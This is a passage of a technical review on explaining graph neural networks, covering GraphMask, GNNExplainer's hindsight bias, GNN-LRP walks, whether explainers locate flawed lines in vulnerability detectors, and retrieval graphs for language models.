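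For images, the nodes are often superpixels, small regions of similar pixels. In the coloured digits that Younesian and colleagues used, each region's feature is its average colour, and edges join regions that touch. An explanation of a model that uses these graphs can't pick out anything smaller than a superpixel.

Programs offer more choices for building the graph. Many models that look for security flaws use a code property graph, which combines the syntax of each statement, the order in which statements can run (control flow), and how statements depend on each other's values (data flow). *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that reserves 10 bytes of memory and later copies ten integers into it, which usually takes 40 bytes. The data-flow edge between the two lines captures the flaw.

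Different models build different graphs from the same program. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two detectors, IVDetect, which uses only dependencies between statements, and Devign, which also includes syntax, control flow and the order of the text. An explainer may therefore return whole statements for IVDetect and fragments of syntax for Devign.

The conversion can even create a shortcut. DeepWuKong, another detector, replaces variable names with symbols such as VAR1. Cheng and colleagues found a case where it gave the same variable different symbols in the flawed and repaired versions of a program. DeepWuKong classified both versions correctly but got both wrong when the researchers changed the order of the symbols. A programmer who saw the explanation only as highlighted source code couldn't have noticed this, because the symbols don't appear there.

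### GraphMask

Schlichtkrull and colleagues developed GraphMask to find out which edges a language-processing GNN uses, and in which layer. It learns a gate for every message in every layer. For the message $m_{u,v}^{(k)}$ from node u to node v in layer k,

$$z_{u,v}^{(k)} = g_\pi\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\big) \qquad \tilde m_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

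The function g is a small neural network with weights π, and h stands for the node states from the previous layer. A gate of 1 keeps the message, and a gate of 0 replaces it with $b^{(k)}$, a learned baseline shared by all messages in that layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues replace messages instead of deleting them because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable if most of those neighbours disappear.

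Training looks for the fewest messages that preserve the output across a dataset D:

$$\max_\lambda \min_{\pi,b} \sum_{(G,X)\in D}\Big[\sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[z_{u,v}^{(k)} \neq 0\big] + \lambda\big(D_\star[f(G,X)\,\|\,f(G_S,X)] - \beta\big)\Big]$$

The double sum counts the messages that GraphMask keeps. $D_\star$ measures how far the output moves when the GNN f runs on the masked graph $G_S$, and β is the largest change allowed. Users choose β, and the size of the explanation follows from it. The multiplier λ grows while the change exceeds β, which forces GraphMask to restore messages. Because a count has no useful gradient, the researchers draw the gates from the Hard Concrete distribution, which can produce exact zeros but still allows training by gradient descent. The weights of the GNN stay fixed.

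The learned baseline can have the same drawback as message suppression. If most reviews in the data are honest, the baseline may be close to 0. Replacing the messages from review t's two honest neighbours with it would then change almost nothing, and GraphMask would treat the links that hid the fraud as superfluous.

### Hindsight bias

GNNExplainer is prone to hindsight bias because it optimises each mask to preserve a prediction the model has already made. It may therefore select a small subgraph even when the model used much more of the graph.

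Schlichtkrull and colleagues demonstrated this with star-shaped graphs, in which 6 to 12 coloured edges lead to a central node. A GNN had to decide whether there were more edges of one colour than of another, such as more black than blue. The GNN was always right, so it must have counted both colours, and a faithful explanation contains every black and every blue edge. But a single black edge is enough to produce the answer "yes", because one black edge is more than zero blue ones. When the answer is "no", an explainer can delete every edge without changing it.

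| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search (deletes as many edges as possible) | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, optimised separately for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck (adds noise to messages) | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Every edge that GNNExplainer marked was relevant, but it missed five out of six relevant edges. GraphMask avoids this by learning one gating function from many graphs and applying it to new ones. At each layer, the function receives only the information available to the GNN at that layer, so it can't use the answer to choose edges. The version optimised separately for each graph scored 41.2, which suggests that sharing the function accounts for most of the improvement.

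With a weaker size penalty, GNNExplainer might have kept more black edges, but it would probably still have dropped the blue ones, since they count against the answer "yes". Integrated gradients also did well, although the researchers chose its cut-off using data with known answers, which wouldn't be available for a real task.

### Question answering and semantic roles

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then applied GraphMask to a model that answers questions by combining information from several documents. The nodes in its graph are mentions of people, places and other entities. Edges join mentions with the same wording, mentions in the same document, and mentions that a separate program identified as referring to the same thing (coreference). A "complement" edge joins any two mentions that are not otherwise linked.

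GraphMask kept 27 per cent of the edges, and accuracy changed by only 0.4 per cent. The table shows how these edges were distributed over the model's three layers.

| Edge type | Share of all edges | Retained, layer 1 | Retained, layer 2 | Retained, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 8.1% | 9.4% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Same document | 13.2% | 5.9% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Coreference | 4.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
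| Complement | 73.5% | 31.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |

The model used complement edges only in the first layer, perhaps to gather general context. An earlier test by the model's developers had suggested that coreference edges contributed little. Only 2.3 per cent of the coreference edges retained by GraphMask joined mentions with the same wording, compared with 32.4 per cent in the whole dataset, so the model seems to need these edges when the wording differs.

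Nobody knows the correct explanation for a model like this, but the researchers could check how important each layer was. Removing the first layer's edges from every example cut accuracy by 26 per cent, while removing the third layer's cut it by about 7 per cent. Yet GNNExplainer had assigned only 4.3 per cent of its total importance to the first layer, and integrated gradients 11.3 per cent. This is good evidence that GraphMask was more faithful here, at least for whole layers. It doesn't confirm that GraphMask chose the right individual edges, though removing a random quarter of the edges it retained did greatly harm performance.

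The analysis also showed that the GNN collects evidence about answers it doesn't predict. Retained edges connected the entity in the question to the predicted answer in 72.1 per cent of cases, and to the average candidate answer in 69.2 per cent. An explanation that showed only the path from the question to the predicted answer would leave out much of this evidence.

The other task was semantic role labelling, working out who did what to whom in a sentence. One model combined a GNN with an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, and another used only a GNN. GraphMask kept 4 per cent of the messages in the combined model and 16 per cent in the other, and both lost less than one per cent of their performance. The combined model probably needed fewer messages because the LSTM had already passed information between words. If so, an explanation of the edges covers only a small part of what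 the combined model does.

The retained edges made grammatical sense. For verbs, the combined model relied most on links to subjects and objects and ignored links to punctuation. The model also had its own gates, which multiplied each message by a number between 0 and 1. Dropping the 42 per cent of messages with the lowest gate values reduced performance by 16.1 per cent. GraphMask had removed 96 per cent of messages with almost no loss, so the gate values were a poor guide to importance.

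### GNN-LRP

An important edge may matter only as part of a longer route. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, therefore score *walks*, the routes that information can take through the layers. A walk follows one edge per layer or stays at the same node. For a GCN, their method, GNN-LRP, works backwards from the output with the rule

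$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J}\sum_{j\in J}\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}\,R_{kL\ldots} \qquad \hat w_{jk} = w_{jk} + \gamma\max(0, w_{jk})$$

Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for the individual numbers in their states. $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the connection between nodes J and K, $h_j$ is the value of number j, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight between j and k. Each number's score is divided among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The setting γ gives positive weights more influence, which makes the scores less noisy.

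For review t, GNN-LRP gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. The honest neighbours score zero because their messages are zero, so the scores do not show the cause of the error.

The method also needs a separate calculation for each walk. If a sentence has 20 words and each has three connections, including one to itself, there are 180 walks through two layers and 4,860 through five. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find the most relevant walks without scoring them all. The amount of computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the result is approximate for walks between whole nodes.

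Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP on a two-layer GCN that classified sentences about films as positive or negative. In one sentence, a simple model that ignored word order and grammar counted "like" as positive although "didn't" came before it, while the GCN handled the combination correctly. GNN-LRP also exposed several flaws in the GCN:

- It misread a sarcastic sentence as positive, because the important walks covered only short phrases such as "more entertained".
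- It treated the name "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative evidence.
- When the researchers averaged the scores over the whole dataset, the name "lewis" turned out to be among the most positive words.

The average is particularly useful for debugging because it can expose biases without anyone having to read thousands of explanations. But the researchers didn't retrain the GCN to remove these biases.

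The image experiment treated VGG-16, a standard image classifier, as a GNN on a grid of positions. In a picture of a teapot, the walks in one part of the network picked out edges, later walks concentrated around the handle, spout and knob, and the last walks met at the teapot's centre. In a picture of a dumbbell, the network first detected the weight and the arm holding it separately, then combined them into one concept. An ordinary heatmap could show that the arm mattered, but not where the network combined the two.

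Walks give more detail, but they don't always identify the important words better. The researchers added words to an empty graph in order of importance and measured the average output along the way. GNNExplainer scored slightly higher than GNN-LRP (20.23 to 20.05), and a random order scored 15.27. GNN-LRP did slightly better when they removed words instead, and it had a clearer lead on images.

### Do explanations point to the faulty lines of code?

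A vulnerability detector predicts whether code contains a security flaw. Programmers then have to find the flaw, so an explanation that marked the right lines would save them work. Early results were encouraging. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (2021), which introduced IVDetect, found that GNNExplainer ranked flawed statements higher than attention weights or gradients did. *Coca* (2024) also reports very poor results for an attention-based explainer. In *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024), GNNExplainer did relatively well on four kinds of GNN, though not as well as the counterfactual explainer CFExplainer.

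Cheng and colleagues compared explainers with random selections and got much worse results. They applied five explainers to four graph-based detectors, using test programs from the public SARD database and real flaws from open-source projects. For each function that a detector had correctly flagged, they measured what share of the relevant lines the top-ranked nodes covered. They distinguished lines that trigger a flaw from lines that programmers change to fix it.

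On SARD, every explainer except Grad-CAM usually covered fewer triggering lines than a random selection. On the real code, explanations for two detectors, Reveal and Devign, covered notably fewer of the fixing lines than random selections. One real flaw was in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and was fixed by changing `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. Reveal correctly flagged the function, but none of the five explainers marked that line.

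Fidelity scores didn't predict which explanations would be useful. DeepLift, a method related to GNN-LRP, had the highest Fidelity+ for two detectors but covered fewer of their triggering lines than would be expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. Their conclusion seems to confuse faithfulness with usefulness, since a faithful explanation should leave out a faulty line that the detector ignores.

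There is strong evidence that detectors ignore such lines. Cheng and colleagues repaired flawed test programs in new ways. For example, one program copied about 100 bytes from an array that held only 50. The database's own repair enlarges the array, but they shortened the copy instead. The four graph-based detectors recognised only 10 to 32 per cent of the new repairs as safe. Across all seven detectors, accuracy was 55 to 87 percentage points lower on the new repairs than on the original ones.

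Das and colleagues tested five detectors, including Reveal and DeepWuKong, by automatically editing the code they were given. When an edit removed the flaw, the detectors still labelled the code vulnerable about 84 per cent of the time. Adding harmless code, such as a condition that can never be true, reduced the share of flaws that graph-based detectors found by up to 29 per cent. Both experiments are more direct evidence of a shortcut than a highlighted line would be, and neither required an explainer.

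*SliceLocator* (2024) attributes the poor explanations to explainers' dependence on detectors that overfit their training data. A further experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this. They retrained Reveal on pairs of flawed and repaired functions with the same number of lines, so that it had fewer irrelevant differences to learn. Grad-CAM's seven highest-ranked nodes then covered 68 per cent of the fixing lines, up from 40 per cent, and GNN-LRP's covered 80 per cent, up from 73. GNNExplainer's result barely changed, so the quality of the explanations also depends on the explainer.

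### Repairing a detector with new examples

Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, tried to remove such shortcuts by adding training examples. They used GPT-4o-mini to make a small edit to each function, either to introduce a flaw or to remove one. The flaws were all failures to check input properly. They trained a detector based on Devign on different mixtures of original and edited functions.

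| Share of original functions in training | Accuracy | Pairs with both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 97.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| 0% | 79.9% | 41.5% |

The detector trained only on original code classified almost everything as safe. When trained on a mixture, it usually told the two versions of a function apart, which is a much harder test than ordinary accuracy.

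The headline result may still be too favourable. In the full dataset, about 97 per cent of the flawed functions were edited by GPT-4o-mini, and 97 per cent of the safe functions are originals. A detector that only recognised these edits could therefore reach about 97 per cent accuracy on test data with the same composition. Egea and colleagues balanced the training data, which should discourage this shortcut, but a test on new flaws written by people would be more convincing.

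They used an explainer called Illuminati to examine what had changed. In one function, the flaw was an unchecked value called `mode`. According to the importance scores, the original detector relied heavily on `EPERM`, a standard error code unrelated to the flaw. After training on an equal mixture, it relied more on the expression that used `mode`. This fits a successful repair, but it is one example, and the measured consistency of explanations across the dataset hardly changed. The repair came from the new examples, and producing them did not require an explanation.

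### Retrieval graphs and language models

Graphs can also supply information to language models. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant material, such as part of a graph, and adds it to the language model's input. In *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026), the system writes the retrieved part as two tables, one of nodes and one of edges. Some retrieved nodes appear without any edges. Explaining the retriever could show why it selected a node, but the language model receives the tables as text, and showing whether it used them would require a separate explanation.

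*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies this later step with a graph. Its nodes are pieces of the question, the retrieved text and the answer, along with the language model's internal activations, and its weighted edges estimate how strongly one node influences another. The graph is itself an explanation of the language model, so any diagnosis based on its shape depends on those estimates being faithful.

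An alternative is a graph model that adds up contributions from nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, mention a 2026 extension of one such model, GNAN, to retrieval for language models. They also show that GNAN's node scores can mislead, since a node that contributes nothing can receive a score of 0.5 just because it is next to one that contributes 1. In a retrieval graph, an irrelevant passage could therefore seem to support an answer.

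The AMIGA model computes each node's contribution from its features and the small patterns it belongs to. These contributions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the output. AMIGA was more accurate than GNAN on eight of ten benchmarks, but ordinary GNNs performed better on most real data.

### Comparison with molecules and networks

Explanations of text are often easier to read than those of molecules or payment networks. Most people can see that an actor's name is a bad reason to call a review positive, but it may take a chemist to notice that a model has picked the wrong atoms. Readable explanations also make some failures obvious, such as when a self-explainable GNN marks punctuation or background pixels as important. Code is between these extremes, because programmers can read a highlighted line but may need the surrounding program to judge it.

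Code has the clearest correct answers to check explanations against, because a known repair shows which lines mattered. Programmers can also change a line and test whether the flaw is gone, which is usually faster and cheaper than altering a molecule and measuring its activity. However, the labels are often unreliable. Cheng and colleagues cite label error rates of 20 to 71 per cent in datasets of real flaws. For question answering, Schlichtkrull and colleagues consider it impossible for people to write down the correct explanation, so they relied on artificial tasks and on removing parts of the model.

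There is little evidence in any field that explanations help correct errors. Explanations exposed biases in the sentiment model, but the researchers didn't try to correct them. Training with marks only partly repaired the GNNs for coloured digits. The large improvement in vulnerability detection came from new training data, as did the improvement in binding affinity models. Code would be a good place to test whether explanations add anything. Researchers could let programmers use them to choose new training examples, then compare the resulting detector with one trained on the same number of examples chosen at random.
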